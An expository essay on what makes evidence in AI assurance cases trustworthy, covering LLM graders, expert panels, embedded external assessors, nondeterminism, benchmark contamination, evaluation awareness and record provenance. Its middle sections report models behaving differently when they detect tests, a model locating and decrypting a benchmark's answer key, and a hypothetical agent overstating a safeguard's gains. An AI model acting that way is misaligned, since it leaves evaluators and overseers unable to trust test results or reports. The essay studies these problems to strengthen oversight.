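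The models' essay marks all correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation is the usual measure for comparing graders, but it mainly reflects whether they rank essays similarly and ignores how harsh they are. On the Portuguese essays, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On the English essays, the gap was 15–33% of the scoring range, compared with about 1% between two trained humans. Switching to another version of a model changed the marks by up to 133 points in 1,000.

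The human marks for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites that published no details of the markers, so they are a weak standard for judging which model was too harsh. The 219-point gap between the models' marks does not depend on the human marks. In a safety test with a pass mark, a gap like this could decide whether a system passes.

Sunkavalli also found that averaging repeated marks from the same model made them more stable but not more accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models, which repeated their own marks exactly 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. It therefore treats self-consistency and agreement with humans as separate properties. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises such work and notes that highly repeatable marks can still correlate only weakly with those of human raters.

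Calibration against human markers helps more. In Sunkavalli's tests, human marks on 30 to 100 of the same essays were enough to remove most of the correctable error. But the sample has to resemble the work the model will mark. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, a language model passed a statistical test for replacing an expert marker on answers written by humans, but failed it on answers written by language models, which are the kind it would have to mark in an AI benchmark.

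An overall agreement score can also hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three language models with a human consensus on whether chatbot replies were safe for users showing signs of psychosis. The overall kappas were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, but those for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. If a safety claim depends on one criterion, the evidence needs to include the kappa for that criterion.

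### Expert judgement

The argument for excluding expert judgement is that outsiders can't check it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, argue that third parties will struggle to trust a developer's probability estimates if they can't reproduce them or follow the reasoning. A developer can also choose its experts, and the disagreement among physicians suggests that different experts might often give different answers.

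However, an assurance case that admitted only counts and measurements would still depend on judgement. Radiologists have to decide which scans are urgent, and somebody has to decide whether patients at the specialist clinic are enough like the hospital's. If the case excluded expert opinion, people would still make these decisions, but the evidence would no longer record who made them and why.

Some claims also concern events that nobody can safely stage. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking biology experts to try their own scenarios on a model that answers even harmful requests. The experts then scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. These scores are fairly weak evidence because the experts were guessing at the experience of people with far less knowledge. But a full trial, in which novices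 tried to make a dangerous pathogen, would be unacceptable.

It is therefore better to set rules for expert judgement than to ban it. The radiologists who wrote the key for the scan-sorting test had not seen the tool's output, so it could not sway them. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed a stricter method that includes questions whose answers the organisers already know, and gives more weight to experts who do well on them. These questions must be close enough to the real one, and may be hard to find for a new kind of AI system.

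Barrett and colleagues propose using a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to estimate how likely it is that particular doubts about a safety case are justified. They use the estimates to calculate confidence in the whole case. They describe the method as reproducible and potentially more transparent than a panel of people, and recommend further investigation.

Such a panel is usefully consistent, but that does not make its estimates objective in any of the three senses. People still use discretion in choosing the models, instructions and background material. A panel made up of the developer's own models is hardly independent. And repeating an estimate about a future cyberattack does not make it a measurement. Using models from several companies might help, since *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a mixed panel of small models matched human ratings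 more closely than one large model did, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. The best support would be a record of past estimates that turned out to be right, which a panel of human experts would also need.

### Independence

A developer that tests its own system usually wants it to pass. This can affect which tests it runs and how it words the report, even if every figure is accurate.

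A report by an AI agent could have the same fault, although the agent has no money at stake. Suppose a developer asks an agent to improve a safeguard and report how well the new version works. If training rewarded the agent for appearing to succeed, the report might present a small gain as a large one. A developer that has agents run and write up its safety tests should have someone recalculate the results from the raw outputs.

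The usual remedy for a developer's bias is an outside assessor. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says the possible benefits include confirming safety claims, adding independent methods and supplementing a company's expertise. How much an assessor can contribute depends on what the developer lets it see.

**Access.** Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss harm a model could do inside the company before release. They also reveal little about the company's monitoring and procedures. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names Apollo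 Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them, during training and internal use as well as in tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December 2026. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning text. They can also review selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce states that its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

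In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom declined, and said that payment never depended on the results. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor may still want the company to invite it back. Transluce and OpenAI already intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

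**Publication.** In its 2025 contract excerpts, OpenAI required assessors to get its written approval before publishing and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under the 2026 terms, Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside the company. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers will know where the evidence has gaps. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles also give developers time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

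Critics disagree about what is wrong with these arrangements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow. Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

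Others worry that assessors will get too close to the companies they assess. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to people. But he told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar scheme in which the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks giving the company any right to redact would be a mistake. An assessor who works closely with a company learns more but becomes less detached, so an assurance case that cites an outside assessment should include the terms on which the assessor worked.

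A model may also behave differently for different assessors. Krywko reports that Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI company. Results from a developer's own staff may therefore differ slightly from what the public would see, even if the staff are honest.

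An independent finding also has little practical value if nobody acts on it. Stephen Casper and colleagues examined 449 outside evaluation reports for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate response. Companies may have fixed some of the problems without announcing it, so the figure measures only public evidence of a response.

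All the arrangements at OpenAI are voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in a US state ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). Even when audits are mandatory, their value as evidence will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on what the auditor can see and publish.

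## What makes evidence repeatable

An assessor who doubts a test result can run the test again, but the second result may differ from the first even if nobody made a mistake. The ICO and the Turing require evidence to be repeatable but don't state who should be able to repeat it or how closely the results must agree. Measurement science has terms for both points, but the computer scientists who borrowed them disagreed about what they mean.

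### Repeatable, reproducible and replicable

The International Vocabulary of Metrology, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), is the standard dictionary of measurement science. Its entry *2.21 measurement repeatability* defines repeatability as precision under certain conditions, where precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. The conditions, listed in *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, are the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, with measurements of the same or similar objects over a short time. Reproducibility is precision when the places, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM adds that a specification should, as far as practical, give the conditions that changed and those that did not.

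Both properties are matters of degree. A bathroom scale that gives 70.1, 70.2 and 70.3 kg for the same person within a minute is repeatable to about 0.1 kg (the standard deviation of the readings), even if the person weighs 67 kg. Metrologists call the cases in between *intermediate precision*. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* explains that in these cases the procedure and place stay the same over a long period, while the operators, calibration or equipment may change. A supplier that reruns its test every month is measuring something like intermediate precision.

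Computing has no agreed definitions of "reproduce" and "replicate". Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found two camps that use the words in opposite senses, and a third group that makes no distinction. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have checked, has used both sets of meanings. It adopted one in 2016 and swapped two of the terms in 2020 to match other sciences, as ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. The swap left an inconsistency on the page of old definitions, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), where the heading for reproducibility now specifies a different experimental setup but the text below it specifies the same one. The new meanings are close to those in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019),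 which calls a result reproducible if the original data and code produce it again, and replicable if a study with new data agrees.

| What happens | JCGM | ACM, 2016 to 2020 | ACM since 2020 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team reruns its own test | Repeatability | Repeatability | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
| Another team reruns it with the first team's code and data | Reproducibility | Replicability | Reproducibility | Reproducibility |
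| Another team builds its own test and collects its own data | Reproducibility | Reproducibility | Replicability | Replicability |

"Repeatable" has competing meanings. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* calls research repeatable if other people can rerun it, which requires the researchers to share their code.

The ICO's definition can't reasonably require more of every piece of evidence than repeatability in JCGM's sense. A test is repeatable in this sense if the supplier gets the same result, within a stated margin, when it reruns the same procedure on the same version of the tool. Requiring reproducibility would exclude many tests that use patients' scans or a proprietary model, because outsiders often can't obtain them. A case can still require an outside team to reproduce the evidence for its most important claims.

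ACM expects repeated results to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, rather than match exactly, and the differences should not change a paper's main claims. The same rule works for an assurance case, where a result is repeatable enough if a rerun would leave the claim as well supported as before.

### Why the same test gives different results

A language model's output varies by design. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

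A language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model from the Qwen family at that setting. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

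Rounding can make a model give different outputs for the same input. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. In a language model, the order of addition depends on other users' traffic, because servers process several users' requests together in a batch and the size of the batch affects that order. Thinking Machines Lab found that another common explanation, the unpredictable order in which a chip's many cores finish, plays no part in the usual process of generating text. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the new choice.

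Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then came out identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, though the engineers had done little to optimise the code. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, soon adopted the approach. A customer who uses a model through a provider's online service still can't choose how the provider runs it.

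A change of wording as small as the one about Feynman's birthplace would not matter to most tests, but rounding can also change scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In the worst case, a small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, or nearly three of the 30 questions. On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. These figures are for a common 16-bit number format, and with 32 bits the variation almost disappeared. Models that reason at length before answering varied most, since a long text contains more near-ties between possible next words.

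Yuan and colleagues recommend either running a test several times with some randomness and reporting the average and its error, or running it once at temperature 0 with 32-bit arithmetic. Several runs are usually better evidence about safety. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making identical outputs the goal at all, with good reason. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 conversation out of 100, a test that forces the same reply every time will probably miss it.

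The scan-sorting tool writes no text, but rounding could affect it too. It may give each scan an urgency score and move those above a threshold to the front of the queue, in which case a scan very close to the threshold might change sides. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that a language model's probabilities can shift between runs even when the text stays the same. Similarly, the supplier should save the scores as well as the decisions, because the scores show how many scans are close enough to the threshold to change sides.

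Prompt wording can make a much larger difference than rounding. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked language models, in several phrasings, whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. On transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motivation behind the exchange, but it answered "test" for more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about the origin of the exchange.

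The software around a model also affects its score. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, Anthropic reported 83.73% for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a single agent and 86.57% for the same model in a multi-agent arrangement. A claim about "Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp" is therefore incomplete unless it states the arrangement.

Unannounced model updates by a provider can also make results hard to repeat, so *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) treats the date and the model's identifier as part of the result. For each of 12,800 responses, Chupilkin stored the time, a fingerprint of the prompt, the model requested, the model that answered, the provider and the raw text.

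*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) draws the consequence from JCGM's definitions: nobody can assess repeatability without knowing the conditions. For an AI test, the people who run it should fix the following where they can, and state them in any case:

- the version of the model and its settings, including temperature, length limits and any decision threshold;
- the test cases and the full prompt, including hidden instructions and the language;
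- the tools the model could use, the number of attempts it had and its budget of time or computing power;
- the chips, number format, batch size and serving software, or the provider's name if the provider controls these;
- the answer key, the marking rule and the version of any model that did the marking, since graders vary too;
- the dates, the number of runs, the result of each run and the reason for excluding any.

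A hospital that rents a model from a provider can hold only some test conditions constant. It should record the rest and treat a later run as a new measurement under changed conditions. If the two results differ, the cause could be the model, the servers or chance, and the hospital may be unable to tell which.

### When one scan decides the result

The supplier's 6 misses in 600 are a rate of 1%, half the hospital's 2% limit, but a worse tool could get the same result by chance. To account for this, statisticians calculate an upper bound on the true miss rate. This bound is the rate *p* at which a random sample of 600 would contain 6 or fewer misses only 5% of the time. At any higher rate, a result this good would be even less likely.

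If the true rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* misses is C(600, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(600 − *k*), where C(600, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* scans out of 600. The bound is the value of *p* for which these chances, added up from *k* = 0 to *k* = 6, come to 0.05. A computer finds it by trial and error. The same calculation for other results gives:

| Misses in 600 | Observed miss rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Within the 2% limit? |
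|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83% | 1.74% | Yes |
| 6 | 1.00% | 1.96% | Yes |
| 7 | 1.17% | 2.18% | No |
| 8 | 1.33% | 2.39% | No |

The claim passes with 6 misses and fails with 7. If the supplier reruns the test on the same 600 scans and one more borderline scan drops into the ordinary queue, the conclusion changes. The observed miss rate would move by less than a fifth of a percentage point, which is excellent repeatability for most purposes but not good enough under ACM's rule, because it changes the main claim.

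A report of a single run with 6 misses would hide this, and would also hide whether the supplier reran the test until it passed. If a rerun is equally likely to give 6 misses or 7, a supplier that runs the test three times and reports the best result has a 7 in 8 chance of a pass. The report should therefore include every run, and the supplier should choose a rule for combining the results before it starts. A cautious rule is to count a scan as missed if the tool misses it in any run.

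Rerunning the tool on the same 600 scans shows how consistent it is on those scans, but provides almost no evidence about how it performs on other patients. Pooling five runs with 6 misses each as 30 misses in 3,000 would give an upper bound of only about 1.4%, which is too low because it counts each scan five times.

A second hospital that collected 600 new urgent scans could reach the opposite conclusion about the same tool. Even if the true miss rate is 1%, half the limit, about 39% of random samples of 600 contain 7 or more misses, enough to fail. The supplier's pass and the second hospital's fail would then both be correct results of a test that is too small for its purpose. With 2,400 urgent scans, the tool could miss up to 36 and still pass, and a tool with a true miss rate of 1% would fail only about 1% of the time.

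### Repeatable results that mislead

Repeating a test exposes errors that vary from run to run, but not errors that are the same every time, such as a bathroom scale always reading three kilos too high. AI tests can have two such constant errors that ordinary measuring instruments don't. The system may already have been exposed to the answers, and it may behave differently because it is being tested.

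If the supplier trained the tool on some of the 600 test scans, the tool might sort those scans correctly from memory. It would do so on every rerun, so the measured miss rate would be repeatable but too low.

Benchmarks for language models leak easily, because developers train on text from the public web. Most leading developers reported their progress using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated and recommends a replacement. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI also examined the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had defective tests, which rejected correct solutions. Rerunning the benchmark would have repeated both errors, the scores raised by leaks and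 the scores lowered by defective tests.

A model with access to the web can also find the answers during the test. On BrowseComp, Anthropic found 11 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an answer by an unintended route. When Anthropic blocked the sources and reran those problems, the model still solved 8. The correction lowered the multi-agent score only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic attributed most of the contamination to papers and blog posts, but pkm-wiki's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reports that in two runs the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it.

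Li and colleagues collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may differ from a provider's usual traffic. The models were also told to look for tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would notice one unprompted or behave differently if they did.

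Chupilkin tested whether models behave differently when they are told the purpose of a test. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios, which varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" at the start of the prompt and ten times without it, giving 12,800 judgements in total. The average rating was 20.72 without the sentence and 7.29 with it. All 20 models became less willing, by between 5 and 27 points.

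The sentence also changed which facts had the most influence. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 when it was included. Chupilkin attributes this mainly to models giving less weight to success and public support, rather than more weight to civilian deaths. Chupilkin does not conclude that any model was being deceptive, and rating an imaginary war is far from any real use. But an evaluator who always included the sentence would keep getting the more peaceful answers, however many times they repeated the test.

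Refusals show a similar effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested models on harmful and harmless requests in six languages. Models refused 13.8 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 3.9 points more of the harmless ones when the prompt described a scored safety evaluation than when it described ordinary use. A notice that the company logs responses to improve its service raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points. Mentioning a safety test therefore seems to affect refusals much more than indicating that someone may read the responses.

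Other results are weaker or more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports 140 comparisons between framings of harmful requests to open models, and only 21 were statistically significant. Calling a request hypothetical raised some models' compliance by up to 30 points, while calling it real or graded lowered compliance by 5 or 6 points. Some models that appeared to recognise tests had only learned what benchmark questions look like, and they did no better than chance at telling tests from real requests when the researchers put both in the same format. In the pilot study for *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), only one model family refused more often when requests were framed as a test than when they were framed as live use, and the differences between families shrank when a second model did the marking. *A Calibrated Instrument for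 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that stated they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

The size of the effect depends on the model, the wording and the task, so a developer has to measure it for their own system. Chupilkin recommends running safety tests both with and without an obvious sign of their purpose and reporting both results. If the results agree, this gives some support for assuming that the model behaves the same way in real use, although the model might still recognise that it is being tested even without the sign. If they differ, the test that looks more like real use is the better basis for claims about real use. For leaks, the remedy is new, unpublished questions. Both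 remedies deliberately change the test, so a case should not rely on repeatability alone.

### Events that nobody can repeat

Much of the information in an assurance case concerns things that happened once. Nobody would repeat an incident in which a patient deteriorated while an urgent scan waited in the ordinary queue. Few could afford to repeat a company's months-long training of a large model. If twelve people spent a weekend trying to make a chatbot give dangerous advice, a second attempt would go differently with other people, and even with the same people, because they would now know which tricks work.

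On a strict reading, the definition excludes all three. But the ICO and the Turing also include information that people record while a system is in use, and most of that concerns particular events on particular days. The strict reading would leave little of that information except tests. The wording supports a looser reading, since "repeatable" describes the information and not the event. On this reading, people must be able to repeat the steps from the record to the conclusion.

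Other sciences already have ways to make analyses repeatable. The phrase "reproducible research" seems to have begun with the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who analysed recordings of seismic waves. From about 1990 he required his students to leave their theses so that a colleague could regenerate the figures with a single command. Epidemiologists can't repeat an outbreak, so the biostatistician Roger Peng and colleagues, quoted by Barba, proposed an "attainable minimum standard" of sharing data and software so that others can check the findings and try alternative analyses. For studies of people, ACM suggests that a second team might inspect the protocol and analyse the collected data independently. The National Academies advise researchers to keep the intermediate results and outputs of any step that they cannot reproduce even in principle.

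A looser standard requires only that the analysis be repeatable, but a second analysis inherits every defect in the record. If a hospital's log omits the minutes when the server was down, every analyst who relies on it will miss them. Repeating the analysis can catch mistakes in arithmetic and interpretation, and sometimes dishonesty, but it can't recover what nobody recorded. It is therefore enough to support a claim about what happened if the record is sound, but rarely enough for a claim about what will happen, which needs either more events or a reason to think the recorded one was typical.

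In the case of the missed scan, two investigators can independently establish from the stored image, the tool's output and the log times that the tool left an urgent scan in the ordinary queue for three hours. This is very weak evidence about the 2% claim, because a tool that meets the limit will still miss some scans. If the hospital kept the same version, it can also run the tool on the stored scan again. A second miss would suggest a consistent weakness with images of that kind. A correct result would suggest that the scan was borderline, or that the settings or version on the day were not what the hospital believed.

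People can test a trained model as often as they like, so they need to repeat the training only to check claims about the training method. In the ICO's robustness example, developers can't show from one training run that the perturbed and adversarial examples made the system robust, since it might have been as robust without them. They would need to train comparable models, perhaps small ones, with and without such examples, and then argue that the result applies to the large model.

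Red-teaming, in which people try to break a chatbot, is more useful when it succeeds. Suppose twelve testers spend a weekend trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a poison. If one succeeds, the transcript is enough to refute a claim that the chatbot never gives them, and the developer can replay the same messages 100 times to see how often the attack works. If all twelve fail, the transcripts show only that these people failed that weekend with the methods they tried, and analyzing the transcripts again would show nothing more. It is therefore most worthwhile to repeat a session that found nothing, using new testers with different methods, which the developer needs to support a claim that attacks rarely succeed.

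## How evidence is recorded, traced and shown to others

Most people who rely on an assurance case will never rerun its tests, so they read a record of what someone else did and decide whether to believe it. The ICO and Turing definition also requires evidence to be "recorded" and "demonstrable".

For a result to be recorded in a useful sense, someone should write it down at or near the time, and the record should identify the system that produced it. If the supplier notes in June that "the tool passed" a test in March, a reader can't tell which version passed or whether the writer remembered correctly. A result is demonstrable if someone other than its author can inspect the record and follow the steps to the conclusion. A supplier that records its evidence well by keeping every output, but shows the hospital only a summary, has demonstrated very little of that evidence because the hospital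 can't inspect the full record.

Identifying the system is harder for AI services than for most software. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, notes that makers of operating systems now commonly publish a fingerprint for each component. Tang explains that leading AI models have no such identity, so the "Model 4.5" people use today may differ from the "Model 4.5" they use tomorrow.

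### The life of an evidence item

An artefact's provenance is the record of who made it, when, how and from what. Its chain of custody is the record of who has held it since. OMG's 2012 version of SACM represents both as a series of events, each with its own details.

| Event | What happens | Example | Details in SACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | A primary item comes into existence | A radiologist writes a reading of a test scan | Time, author, approver, owner, curator, place, method, period of validity |
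| Generation | Somebody derives an item from earlier ones | The supplier compiles the test report | The same as for creation |
| Acquisition | An organisation takes custody of an existing item | The hospital receives the report | Time, who acquired it, approver, owner, curator, place, method |
| Transfer | Custody changes | The hospital passes the report to an auditor | Time, old and new curators, approver, new owner, new place, method |
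| Revocation | Somebody withdraws the item | The supplier withdraws a batch of readings | Time, who withdrew it, approver and, where they apply, owner, curator and method |

The curator looks after the item within the organisation that owns it. SACM also identifies the author and approver separately, so a reviewer can see whether a second person took responsibility for the record.

The 2012 list has no event for changing an item, although people correct answer keys and reports. A later SACM text from OMG includes modification, and describes the history of events as a way to build confidence that people have managed an artefact properly. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the current formal version, and a beta of version 2.4 came out in September 2026.

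In the 2012 version, OMG treats events as plain records, not as assertions that people can challenge. This seems too trusting, because a supplier can backdate an entry or name an approver who never read the report. Reviewers should be able to dispute the history of an evidence item as well as its content.

An item can also simply expire. Revocation is stronger, because nobody may use a revoked item to support an argument any longer. Suppose the supplier discovers that one radiologist could see the tool's output while reading 150 of the 600 urgent test scans, and withdraws those readings. The supplier and the hospital then have to re-examine:

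- the 150 scans, which need new readings by someone who has not seen the output;
- the radiologist's other readings, in case the same thing happened there;
- the count of misses, since the remaining 450 scans would support the 2% limit only if the tool missed no more than 3 of them;
- Claim 3, that the answers were correct, then Claim 1, that the tool missed few urgent scans, and then the main claim;
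- every other document that repeats the 1% miss rate, such as the supplier's model card or another hospital's assurance case.

The supplier can find the affected documents only if each derived record lists its sources. The supplier should also keep the withdrawn readings and mark them as revoked. If it deleted them, a later reviewer could not tell why the result had changed or whether the withdrawal was justified.

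### A sample record

The record below is for the supplier's test report. All its details are invented. Most entries follow SACM, with details that an AI test needs, such as the model file's fingerprint and the urgency threshold.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Item | Test report 14: the tool missed 6 of 600 urgent scans |
| Claims | Supports Claim 1 directly and the main claim indirectly |
| Generated | 10 March 2026, 16:20, at the supplier's test laboratory, by the test engineer |
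| Approved | 12 March 2026, by the supplier's head of quality |
| Method | Test procedure, version 2; three runs; a scan counts as missed if the tool missed it in any run |
| System tested | Version 3.1, model file with fingerprint 7c1e…a904, urgency threshold 0.62 |
| Made from | The tool's outputs (fingerprint 03bd…11f7) and the radiologists' readings (fingerprint e95a…6c20) |
| Exclusions | None |
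| Acquired | 2 April 2026, by the hospital; curator: the clinical safety officer |
| Valid until | The supplier next changes the tool or its settings |
| Access | Full record for the hospital and its auditors; summary for patients |
| Revoked | No |

The hospital can use this record to work out whom to ask and what to ask them, but it still has to trust the supplier for almost every entry. Some technical methods can reduce this reliance by making parts of the record checkable.

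### Hashes, signatures and logs

The fingerprints in the sample record are cryptographic hashes, which are short strings that a program calculates from files. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character string whether the file holds one scan or an entire model. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

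The supplier calculates a hash of the model file on the day of the test and writes it in the report. The hospital later calculates the hash of the file on its own server. If the two match, the hospital has exactly the file that the report identifies, which is strong evidence for most of Claim 4, that the hospital runs the version the supplier tested. The match does not cover anything outside the file, such as the urgency threshold, unless the supplier hashes that too. It also cannot show that the supplier tested this file, since anyone can copy a hash into a report.

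Hashes can also show that test materials haven't changed. If the supplier publishes a hash of the scans and answer key before the test, it can't drop a difficult scan afterwards without changing the hash. Someone must eventually see the files and recalculate the hash to detect such a change.

A digital signature connects a statement to the holder of a secret key. The signer's software hashes the statement and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the statement since. For the test report, the supplier could sign a statement that includes the procedure and the hashes of the model, the scans, the answer key and the report.

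The signature proves that someone with the supplier's key signed exactly those words. Its main value is that the supplier can't easily deny the statement later, unless someone stole the key. The signature doesn't prove that the statement or its date is true, because an engineer could sign an invented figure of 6 misses as easily as a measured one, and could type any date.

Customers who use a model through an online service don't have the model file, so they can't hash it. They would need a signature on each output that links it to a specific set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype of this.

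An append-only log can provide evidence of when a record was made. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the link to every later one. If the log's operator regularly publishes the latest hash, outsiders who keep copies can detect any later change to the entries it covers. They also know that each entry is at least as old as the first published hash that covers it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that preserve certificates of which code an AI service was running, so an auditor can check what ran on a particular day long afterwards.

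A log contains only the events that someone enters, so a supplier could rerun a test until the tool passes and log only the last run. Requiring an entry before each test begins would help, because an abandoned test would leave an entry with no result. However, the supplier could still run practice tests on a computer that isn't connected to the log.

### Tests in protected hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. It can produce evidence of which software ran during a test without relying on the word of the company that ran it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one for a test in which the evaluator could not see the model and the developer could not see the questions. Their method works roughly as follows:

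1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the hashes. Engineers call the signed result an attestation.
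4. The developer and the evaluator each compare these hashes with those of the software they expect. To get the expected values, they or someone they trust can build the software from its public source code, which must produce an identical file every time.
5. If the hashes match, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted. Each side approves the code that the other wants to run.
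6. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever parties they agreed on.

Companies often also want to hide part of their code. Trask and colleagues let a party black out sections, provided software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only basic operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

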